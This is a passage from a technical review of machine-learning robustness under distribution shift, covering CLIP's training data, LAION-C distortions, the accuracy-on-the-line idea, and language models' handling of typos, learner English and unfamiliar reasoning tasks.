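For PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the subset was only 250 of 3,929 images. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not explain their results, because rank correlations show the same pattern. They do for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation for hospital 5 is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produces the negative correlation reported there.

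OODSelect chooses examples by the errors models make on them, so the selection itself might create the pattern. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also appeared in held-out models and, more weakly, in held-out families of designs, which would not share errors peculiar to the models used for selection. Random subsets of the same size kept their strong positive correlation.

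The size of the subsets is easier to misread, because a subset can show the inverse pattern even if better models do worse on only some of its images. Suppose that better models gain 60 points on 30 out of 100 images, do no better or worse on 50, and lose 20 points on the remaining 20. They gain 14 points on average over all the images. Without the first 30, they lose an average of about 6 points on the other 70. The inverse pattern then covers 70% of the data, although better models do worse on only 20%. The correlation on those 70 images can also be close to −1, because it measures how consistent the decline is, not how large.

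Wrong labels in the test data could also produce the pattern. In a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time will agree with a wrong label 30% of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time will do so only 10% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the most frequently misclassified examples usually show a correlation near zero. But examples that every model gets wrong cannot show any correlation, and on the X-rays the 5,000 to 10,000 hardest examples do show a moderately negative one, around −0.4. Vision-language models used zero-shot provide better evidence against the explanation. Among these models, the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the chosen X-rays was 0.94, but wrong labels should have made the better models score lower here too, provided that they could do the task at all.

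The chosen X-rays also differ modestly from the rest in medical content. One category, conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole set. OODSelect therefore gives good reason to think that averages hide groups of patients for whom the model that is better overall performs worse. It is less useful for protecting those patients, because it gives no rule for recognizing others like them.

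### Tables of people and places

Most of the evidence for a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data comes from images, which usually contain what a person needs to label them. A row in a table often lacks that information. For example, two people with the same age, education and occupation can have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico, but the table has no column for local wages. Moving a model from one place to the other therefore causes concept shift.

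Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They ran 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift. Where it was strong, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on data from the new place much less reliably.

One way to find the cause of a loss in accuracy is to compare the two populations on the inputs they share. Suppose a model's error rises from 14% in the state where it was trained to 30% in another. On the kinds of people found in both states, its error is 15% with the training state's answers and 27% with the other state's. That 12-point difference is concept shift. Of the remaining four points, one comes from a different mix of familiar people and three from people who were rare in training. Importance weighting could address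 the one-point loss but not the 12-point loss, which requires new labels or the missing variable.

### Predictions without labels

When models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall on a line, developers can estimate accuracy on the shifted data without labeling it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. If agreement on familiar data and agreement on shifted data form a line, accuracy tends to follow a line with the same slope and intercept. A developer can fit the agreement line, then use it to convert a model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the shifted data.

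Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that under a spurious correlation, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives a moon shape instead of a line, and that the points for agreement form a second moon above the first. An estimate of accuracy based on agreement would then tend to be too high.

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, claim to predict a model's robustness from its weights, without any data. They use statistics of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. One is the stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2 / \|W\|_2^2$, which is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and larger if many directions matter. They computed these statistics for 116 models of language, images, proteins and other data, and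 compared them with each model's drop in accuracy on shifted data.

Across all 116 models, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the drop. Bae and colleagues then divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and selected a statistic for each group. The average correlation rose to 0.824 in absolute value, and the selected statistics correctly ordered 92% of the pairs within groups.

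Those groups contain between 5 and 16 models. With five models, an unrelated statistic has a 13% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative. Seven different statistics appear among the 15 selected. If seven unrelated statistics were tried on five models, the chance that at least one reached 0.8 would be about 63%. The real chance is lower because the statistics overlap and Bae and colleagues use theory to narrow the candidates. Still, selection alone could explain a good part of the improvement.

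Model size explains another part. The number of parameters alone has an average correlation of 0.686 within groups, and in six groups it does at least as well as the selected statistic. Three of those groups are families of language models (Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV), each with one design in five sizes, so any quantity that grows steadily with size would rank the models in each family the same way.

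The best evidence for the method is that Bae and colleagues recorded their predictions before testing additional families of models for brain recordings, genomes and proteins. They predicted the direction of the relation correctly in all three cases, but random guessing would do so one time in eight. Because the direction differs between groups of models, a developer with a new kind of model would first need results on shifted data from similar models, and the method is supposed to make such results unnecessary.

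Even a correct ranking would be of limited use for choosing a model, since it ranks models by how much their accuracy drops from familiar to new data, not by how accurate they are. Bae and colleagues also report a change to the models that narrowed the drop by 24% and kept 87.5% of their performance on familiar data. If a model had 80% accuracy on familiar data and 60% on new data, those figures would mean 70% and about 55% after the change. The drop would be smaller, but the model would be less accurate on both kinds of data.

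## Experiments that change the training data

Comparing existing models rarely shows why one is more robust than another, because models from different developers usually differ in data, size, architecture and training method. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the data by training the same network several times on different data and testing every copy on the same shifted inputs. Large models are expensive to retrain, so most of these experiments use smaller versions of the models they are meant to explain.

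Much of this work began with CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. OpenAI used contrastive training on 400 million captioned images to make each image's embedding closer to its own caption's than to other captions'. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no ImageNet labels.

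Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. These are the accuracies for the ResNet-50 versions:

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 35.8% | 39.8% |
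| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% |

CLIP was 16 points less accurate on ImageNet but 25 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, which gave it unusually high effective robustness. But on artificially altered images, such as those in ImageNet-C, its effective robustness was about the same as that of ordinary classifiers and its accuracy was lower. CLIP was also much easier to mislead by writing the name of a wrong class on the picture, probably because words in web images often match the caption.

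### What made CLIP robust

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five of the differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers that might explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

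They ruled out the number of images as an explanation, based on earlier work by Taori, Miller and their colleagues. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, so the model moves to a lower point on the same line relating the two accuracies.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

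Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing language from a dataset that does make CLIP more robust. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs with captions. They first trained a network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images that they could label by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

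More than a hundred variations of the prompts produced no real gain either. Some raised effective robustness, but only by reducing accuracy, and replacing some answers with random guesses can have the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

That left the distribution of the training images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its data, but their experiments mainly show that Flickr photographs in YFCC produce more robust models than ImageNet does. They did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. OpenAI's dataset is also private, so they could not remove parts of it and retrain. (Captions may still matter for other kinds of robustness. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that more descriptive ones help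 CLIP with classes that are rare in training.)

### Mixing data sources

If diverse training data makes models robust, combining datasets should make them more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training CLIP models on six sources: YFCC, LAION (images from across the web), Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the source made almost no difference. Models trained on the carefully curated Wikipedia images were not consistently more robust than those trained on sources with little filtering.

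Training on a mixture of two sources gave effective robustness between the levels from each source alone. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION have much higher effective robustness than models trained on YFCC. When ImageNet-R accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on 7.5 million images from each source fell on a line between the lines for the two sources, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 15 million images from each source gave nearly the same line as the smaller equal mixture. Adding YFCC to LAION therefore doubled the training set but reduced effective robustness on ImageNet-R. It could still have raised accuracy, because a larger training set moves a model up its line.

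These results fit the idea that each source helps with test images that resemble its own. Diversity alone does not explain them, because a mixture of two sources is more diverse than either one.

### Training without drawings

A direct test of that idea is to remove everything of one kind from the training data. Researchers had earlier removed only the LAION images most similar to the test images, and CLIP models trained on the rest were still robust. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions such as drawings and paintings, so the models could still have learned what sketches look like from other sketches.

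Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole category:

1. They started with a version of LAION-400M from which near-duplicates had already gone, leaving about 200 million images.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as natural and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. Collages and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous.
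3. They used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers, and set a strict confidence threshold so that 98% of the images assigned to each category in a validation set were correct.
4. They applied the classifiers to the full collection, which gave 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They left out the remaining 64%.
5. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. ImageNet-R, for example, included natural photographs.

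They then trained the same CLIP model from scratch on four datasets of equal size. Averaged over the cleaned test sets, accuracy was:

| Training images (57 million in total) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

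Training without renditions lowered accuracy on them by 22 points, or 55%, compared with training on the random sample. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which may have contributed to the difference, but the second row shows that they were not the main cause. Replacing natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

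The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing drawings. The effective robustness of the model trained on natural images fell to about that of classifiers trained on ImageNet. The true loss may be slightly larger than measured, because LAION-Natural could still contain some renditions. About 5% of the held-out labelled images that the filtering classifier marked as natural were not.

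Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization. Their evidence is strong for renditions, but the same experiment showed no such loss on shifts between kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong), the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. This robustness could be a general skill learned from varied photographs, or it could again come from familiarity, since millions of web photographs probably include chairs lying on their sides. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it separated images only by style.

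### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to reduce familiarity is to keep the model and make test images unlike anything in its training data. Blur, noise and JPEG compression no longer serve this purpose, because web collections are full of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
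- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** alternately brightens and darkens the squares of a grid.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the classes are 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gives about 6%. A standard measure of the distance between image collections put LAION-C at about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C at about 40. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal language models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Some of the accuracies, in percent and averaged over the five strengths, were:

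| | Average | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 68 | 49 | 54 | 71 | 97 | 81 | 53 |
| ViT-H, first trained on LAION | 57 | 45 | 51 | 70 | 88 | 64 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 43 | 45 | 65 | 80 | 54 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 20 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 7 |
| Best human | 55 | 58 | 55 | 79 | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| Average human | 47 | 51 | 44 | 71 | 53 | 34 | 29 |

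The best models outperformed the best people overall, so their robustness cannot come entirely from training on the same distortions. But they probably solved the task differently from people, and they made different mistakes. People did better on mosaics and glitched images, which require putting together the overall shape, while models did much better when shapes or stickers covered the object. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, so a correct answer may come from the background. EVA's training included filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with covered objects. If so, shapes and stickers were less new to EVA than intended.

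Training on web data can leave a model less robust to new distortions than other training does. Two ViT-Base classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 85.4% and 85.5%, but their scores differed on LAION-C, which tests new distortions. The one first trained on LAION captions scored 36.4%. The other, first trained with strong image augmentation on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection much smaller than LAION, scored 47.1%. The models also differed in how finely they divided the image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

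Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the ViT-H on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Most of the distorted pictures it had misclassified therefore contained enough information to classify them correctly, but the model had not learned to use that information from web data.

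### Text, speech and weather

For language models, the closest counterpart to accuracy on the line relates a model's loss on one collection of text to its loss on another. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during training, and found that the two losses follow a curve:

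$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two collections, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved it, and changing the model size or optimizer settings also had little effect.

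Some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters are below. C4 is a collection of cleaned web pages, The Pile (here without copyrighted texts) is a mixture of many sources, and FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value. The last column averages the loss on the correct answers to five sets of questions:

| Training text | Model | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on questions |
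|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.89 | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 4.05 | 3.29 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 4.13 | 3.31 | 4.75 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss on The Pile 1.14 higher than the one trained on The Pile itself, so it typically gave the correct next piece of text about a third of the probability that the Pile-trained model did. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave the best results on the questions, but for Llama, more than 80% of its advantage over C4 came from MMLU, a set of exam questions. C4 did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which ask about everyday situations. As with the image sources, the best training text depended on what the test resembled. All these tests used clean text, so they do not measure how well the models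 handle errors in their input.

Speech recognition developers have also moved from narrow, clean data to varied web data. Older systems such as wav2vec and HuBERT were trained largely on audiobook readings, while OpenAI's Whisper was trained on transcribed audio from the web. *OLMoASR* (2025) kept Whisper's architecture and training recipe but used an openly documented collection of web audio, filtered for quality. Its models outperformed wav2vec and HuBERT on a range of benchmarks with short and long recordings. This shows that a strong recognizer does not require OpenAI's private dataset, but it is unclear how much of the improvement over the older systems comes from the data, because their architectures and training methods also differ.

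Weather models allow an especially clear test of extrapolation because an experimenter can remove the strongest storms from the training data and then test the model's forecasts of them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). "Gray swan" is their name for a possible event so rare that it may be missing from the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites this work among evaluations that found substantial shortcomings in forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather, and raised the concern that learned forecasts work only in conditions common in the training data.

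More recent models do well on actual cyclones. The same 2026 paper tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 of them. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. But a model that forecasts actual cyclones well may still fail when its training data contain no comparable storms. Models can also struggle with storms of ordinary strength that behave in rare ways. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

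### Filtering for quality

Developers usually filter web data before training, and the results on renditions suggest that this can make models less accurate on the kinds of images removed. LAION-Natural is in effect a filtered dataset. Training on it instead of a random sample of the same size raised accuracy on natural images by 2.7 points but lowered accuracy on renditions by 22 points. A developer who tested only on natural images would have thought the filter improved the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, leaving noisy images out of the training set similarly made networks far less accurate on them.

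Filtering does not always reduce robustness, though. Nguyen and colleagues note that models trained on web images and captions filtered by an existing CLIP model can be more robust to some shifts. Filtering can also lower accuracy by removing too much data. When Fang and colleagues kept only images with English captions, their dataset shrank by a fifth and accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5% on ImageNet and from 24.0% to 20.3% on ImageNetV2. Because accuracy fell on both test sets, the smaller dataset is a more likely explanation than a specific loss of robustness.

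Recent experiments on text have mostly studied how bad training data affect learning, not how clean training data affect the handling of bad inputs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), raising the share of noise in the training data from 10% to 50% increased the loss from 3.66 to 3.83, an increase of about 18% in the model's uncertainty about each next piece of text. Adding a short first stage of training on artificial sequences reduced the two losses to 3.62 and 3.77.

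These results weaken the case for removing imperfect text from the training set, but they don't show whether keeping it is useful. A model can learn well despite noisy training text and still misread a garbled question. Measuring the effect of filtering would require training the same model on filtered and unfiltered text, then testing both versions on the same misspelled or badly transcribed inputs. The image experiments suggest that the result would depend on whether the filter had removed text with those particular faults.

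### General skills or familiar inputs

Broad training data may make a model robust by teaching general skills, such as recognizing a dog by its shape, that work on kinds of input the model has never seen. Or it may cover so many kinds of input that few test sets are new to the model. The LAION experiment supports the second explanation for renditions, since most of CLIP's advantage disappeared when drawings were removed from the training data.

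But some skill transfers between kinds of image. The model trained on natural images still got 17.8% of renditions right, far more than it would have by guessing. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to different-sized sets of natural images, the models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The models apparently learned features from natural images that were also useful for renditions, and then needed only a modest number of renditions to learn how to apply them.

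Broad data may therefore do more to make new skills easier to learn than to remove the need to learn them. If so, the developer's choice of which examples to add matters a good deal. As in the MRI and deraining experiments, variety helps when it covers what will change in deployment.

Adding sketches of animals to a training set may not teach a model to recognize sketches of furniture. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models while controlling which styles were in the training data and which classes appeared in each style. The models needed training on many styles to handle an entirely new one. But models trained on some classes in the test style could do surprisingly badly on other classes in that style, sometimes worse than models trained without that style.

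## Language models on noisy text and unfamiliar problems

Users' messages to language models can contain typing errors, rambling dictation and language learners' mistakes. They may also pose problems unlike anything in the training data. Noise in the text usually doesn't change the correct answer, just as blurring a photograph usually doesn't change what it shows, but a new problem may require a procedure the model has never learned.

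### How a misspelling changes the input

A language model receives tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, instead of letters. A common word such as "paper" is usually a single token that appears in a vast number of training sentences. The misspelling "paoer" is not in the vocabulary, so the software splits it into fragments, perhaps "pa", "o" and "er". The model must then infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

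Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, altered questions from six benchmarks in 17 ways, six imitating typing and eleven imitating dictation. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy tended to fall more when an alteration left fewer of a question's original tokens intact (the correlation between surviving tokens and the change in accuracy was 0.79). Adding new tokens next to the original ones affected accuracy much less.

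The models' accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained a typing error, but with an error in every word it fell by as much as 40 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop also depended on the kind of error. When each kind changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for swapping or doubling them.

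### Speech and learners' English

Dictated questions lowered accuracy more than typical typing errors did. On GSM8K, conversational transcripts with long chains of clauses and fillers such as "um" lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 4.2 for neighbouring-key typos and 0.6 for doubled letters. Deleting the fillers did not help. The gap between speech and typing appeared in mathematics and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, but not in multiple-choice tests.

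To find out why, Hu and colleagues examined 20 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in written form but failed in spoken form. In most cases the model had misread the problem, and none of the failures was an arithmetic mistake. One problem involved two DVDs that each last for 1,000 plays, one already played 356 times and the other 135 times. The model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 remaining plays from the written version, but when given the spoken version it applied the limit to the two DVDs combined and got 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

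The most harmful alteration was having a language model compress the spoken question, as some dictation tools do. This lowered scores on GSM8K by 26.3 points. But an automatic judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning, so part of the drop came from questions that no longer had the original answer.

Hu and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 of the GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The loss from randomly replaced letters fell from 7.3 points to about zero, but the loss from conversational speech only fell from 6.4 to 5.5, and the loss from compression rose from 27.0 to 33.5. They relate this to how many original tokens survive, but that doesn't quite fit, because replacing letters destroys tokens too. A simpler explanation is that a reasoning model can work out a misspelled word from its context but cannot recover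 a fact that the rewrite left out. If so, typing errors probably matter less for current models that reason before answering than most results in this section suggest.

Fine-tuning was less useful because it closed the gap for conversational speech in Llama-3.1-8B only by lowering accuracy on written questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. A language model wrote the "spoken" questions used in the experiments, so they lack the errors of real speech recognition. Despite the paper's title, the tests also used single questions rather than agents carrying out tasks.

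Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) included stronger models in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They rewrote questions in simulated beginner-level English, with grammar typical of speakers of eight other languages, and added typing errors at three rates. On the MMLU exam questions, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the originals and 80.8% with the most typing errors. It averaged about 70% on the questions in learners' English and about 66% when those questions also had typing errors.

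These figures probably overstate how hard it is for models to understand learners. All four models scored 19 to 22 points lower on GSM8K questions rewritten in learners' English, although they differed greatly in ability. Such similar losses suggest that the rewriting removed information, which is easy to do when turning a precise question into beginner's English. Real learners can also keep the technical terms they need.

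Typing errors lowered scores more than learners' English did on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 52.9% with typing errors and to 64.3% with learners' English. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, because a model fails the check if it copies a misspelling of a word the instruction asks for.

### Event detection in Bangla

*Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bangla news, compares two kinds of language model on real speech transcripts. The models were trained to find the word that signals an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assign it to one of 40 types. Encoder models (BanglaBERT and XLM-R) label each token in the sentence, while generative models (Gemma and Llama) write out the event word and its type.

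The noisy tests were automatic transcripts of television news and newspaper sentences with simulated misspellings in 10% to 40% of the words. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed events and false alarms and gives every event type equal weight. Higher is better:

| Model | Training text | Clean news | Transcripts | Misspelled news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | Clean news | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
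| BanglaBERT Large | News and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R Large | Clean news | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| XLM-R Large | News and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Clean news | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | News and transcripts | 65.6 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean news | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

After training on clean news, BanglaBERT Large lost an average of 14.6 points on the two noisy tests and XLM-R Large lost 11.4, while the generative models Gemma and Llama lost 4.0 and 2.7. Sijan and colleagues conclude that generative models are more robust. Their absolute drop was smaller, but XLM-R Large still had the highest average score on noisy text, at 59.2 compared with 56.6 for Gemma and 54.9 for Llama. The transcripts also contain different sentences from the clean test, so some of the drop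 on them may reflect harder examples.

The generative models' advantage over the encoders was clearest when the event word itself was misspelled, possibly because an encoder has to label the very tokens that the misspelling has broken up. When only the surrounding words were misspelled, most differences between the two kinds of model were not statistically significant.

Adding transcripts to the training data raised the two encoders' scores on transcripts by 11 to 12 points but their scores on misspelled news by only 1 to 2. The image classifiers had likewise learned to handle one kind of noise and not another. The generative models gained 5 to 7 points on misspelled news, but they gained about as much on clean news, so they had mostly become better at the task in general.

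### Does accuracy on clean text predict robustness?

Studies of many models seem to disagree about whether larger models are more robust to noisy text. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) put typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in exam questions. It found no clear link between size and robustness across 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest, lost the most accuracy on a set of story-based reasoning problems, while the much smaller Gemma-2-2B stayed close to its original score on MMLU-Pro. But MMLU-Pro is a hard exam with ten options per question, and a small model that gets few answers right has little accuracy to lose.

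Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to sort each request into one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm, without training on examples. Typing errors reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the best model on clean requests, by 11.7%, but reduced the accuracy of the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 1.3%. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean text does not predict robustness to typing errors.

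They describe these losses as percentage points, but with 500 requests, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so drops of 11.7 and 1.3 points are impossible. Both figures fit exactly as relative losses, of 42 out of 359 correct answers and 4 out of 312. On misspelled requests, the first model was therefore still slightly more accurate than the second, at 63.4% against 61.6%, even though its relative loss was nine times as large.

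The ratio of nine is also fragile, because it depends on a net loss of only four answers under one random set of errors. The conclusion is based mainly on this pair, since Ganesh and colleagues report no correlation across models. Their test of lowercase text is even less informative. It changed no score for any of the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean requests, most likely because the requests were already lowercase.

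Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, appear to find the opposite. In their experiments, performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Every question came in 24 versions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of randomness in the model's output. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

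One of the two studies measures how much misspellings reduce accuracy, and the other measures whether answers stay the same, right or wrong. The noise in the second study's 24 versions was either a random string around the prompt or another character in place of each space, and none of the versions contained misspellings.

More importantly, Ganesh and colleagues compare models on one task, whereas the 92.4% comes from 54 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets range from judging film reviews (97% average accuracy) to graduate-level science questions (45%). Differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in the published accuracy scores, so the strong relation mainly shows that models answer more consistently on easy tasks than on hard ones.

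A model's accuracy on a dataset can be a poor guide to its robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but answered consistently on 78% and 56% of the questions, respectively. They also cite results for 14 models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, where robustness means how little a model's score varies between versions. The most robust model was Llama 3.1 8B, whose score was stable because it was almost always wrong, with only 4% of its answers correct.

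Both findings can therefore be true. If a model is nearly always right on a task, a developer can expect rewording to change few of its answers. But a developer choosing between two models for a service full of typing errors still has to test both on misspelled requests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to measure robustness less as models improve, but their results do not support that for misspellings, which they did not test. (The studies of accuracy on the line also compared models on one shift at a time, so they are closer to the developer's choice.)

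### Reasoning outside the training data

Testing a language model on unfamiliar problems is difficult when its training data are secret. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial data. In their environment, DataAlchemy, every problem is a short string of letters and a list of operations to apply to it. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The other moves every letter one position along the string, and the last letter to the front.

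Applying the first operation to ABCD gives NOPQ, and applying the second to that gives QNOP. The model writes the intermediate string before the final one, which is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. Because the training data are fully known, the experimenters can decide exactly what is new in a test:

- **Task.** The models were almost perfect on combinations of operations from training and almost always failed on new ones. Some failures had correct steps and a wrong answer, while others had the reverse.
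- **Length.** Models trained on strings of four letters failed on shorter and longer strings, and tended to produce output of the familiar length.
- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or changing parts of the prompt lowered accuracy. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations mattered most, and changes to the other words mattered little.

Answers with wrong steps can still be correct because the order of the two operations changes only the intermediate string. Moving the letters first gives DABC and then QNOP, and the other order also ends in QNOP. A model trained on one order could reproduce its usual steps when asked for the other and still end with the right answer. This is good evidence that a written chain of reasoning can be a learned pattern instead of the procedure the question asked for.

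Fine-tuning on very few examples of a new combination quickly restored accuracy. Zhao, Tan and colleagues interpret this as an extension of what is familiar to the model rather than a sign of general reasoning. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

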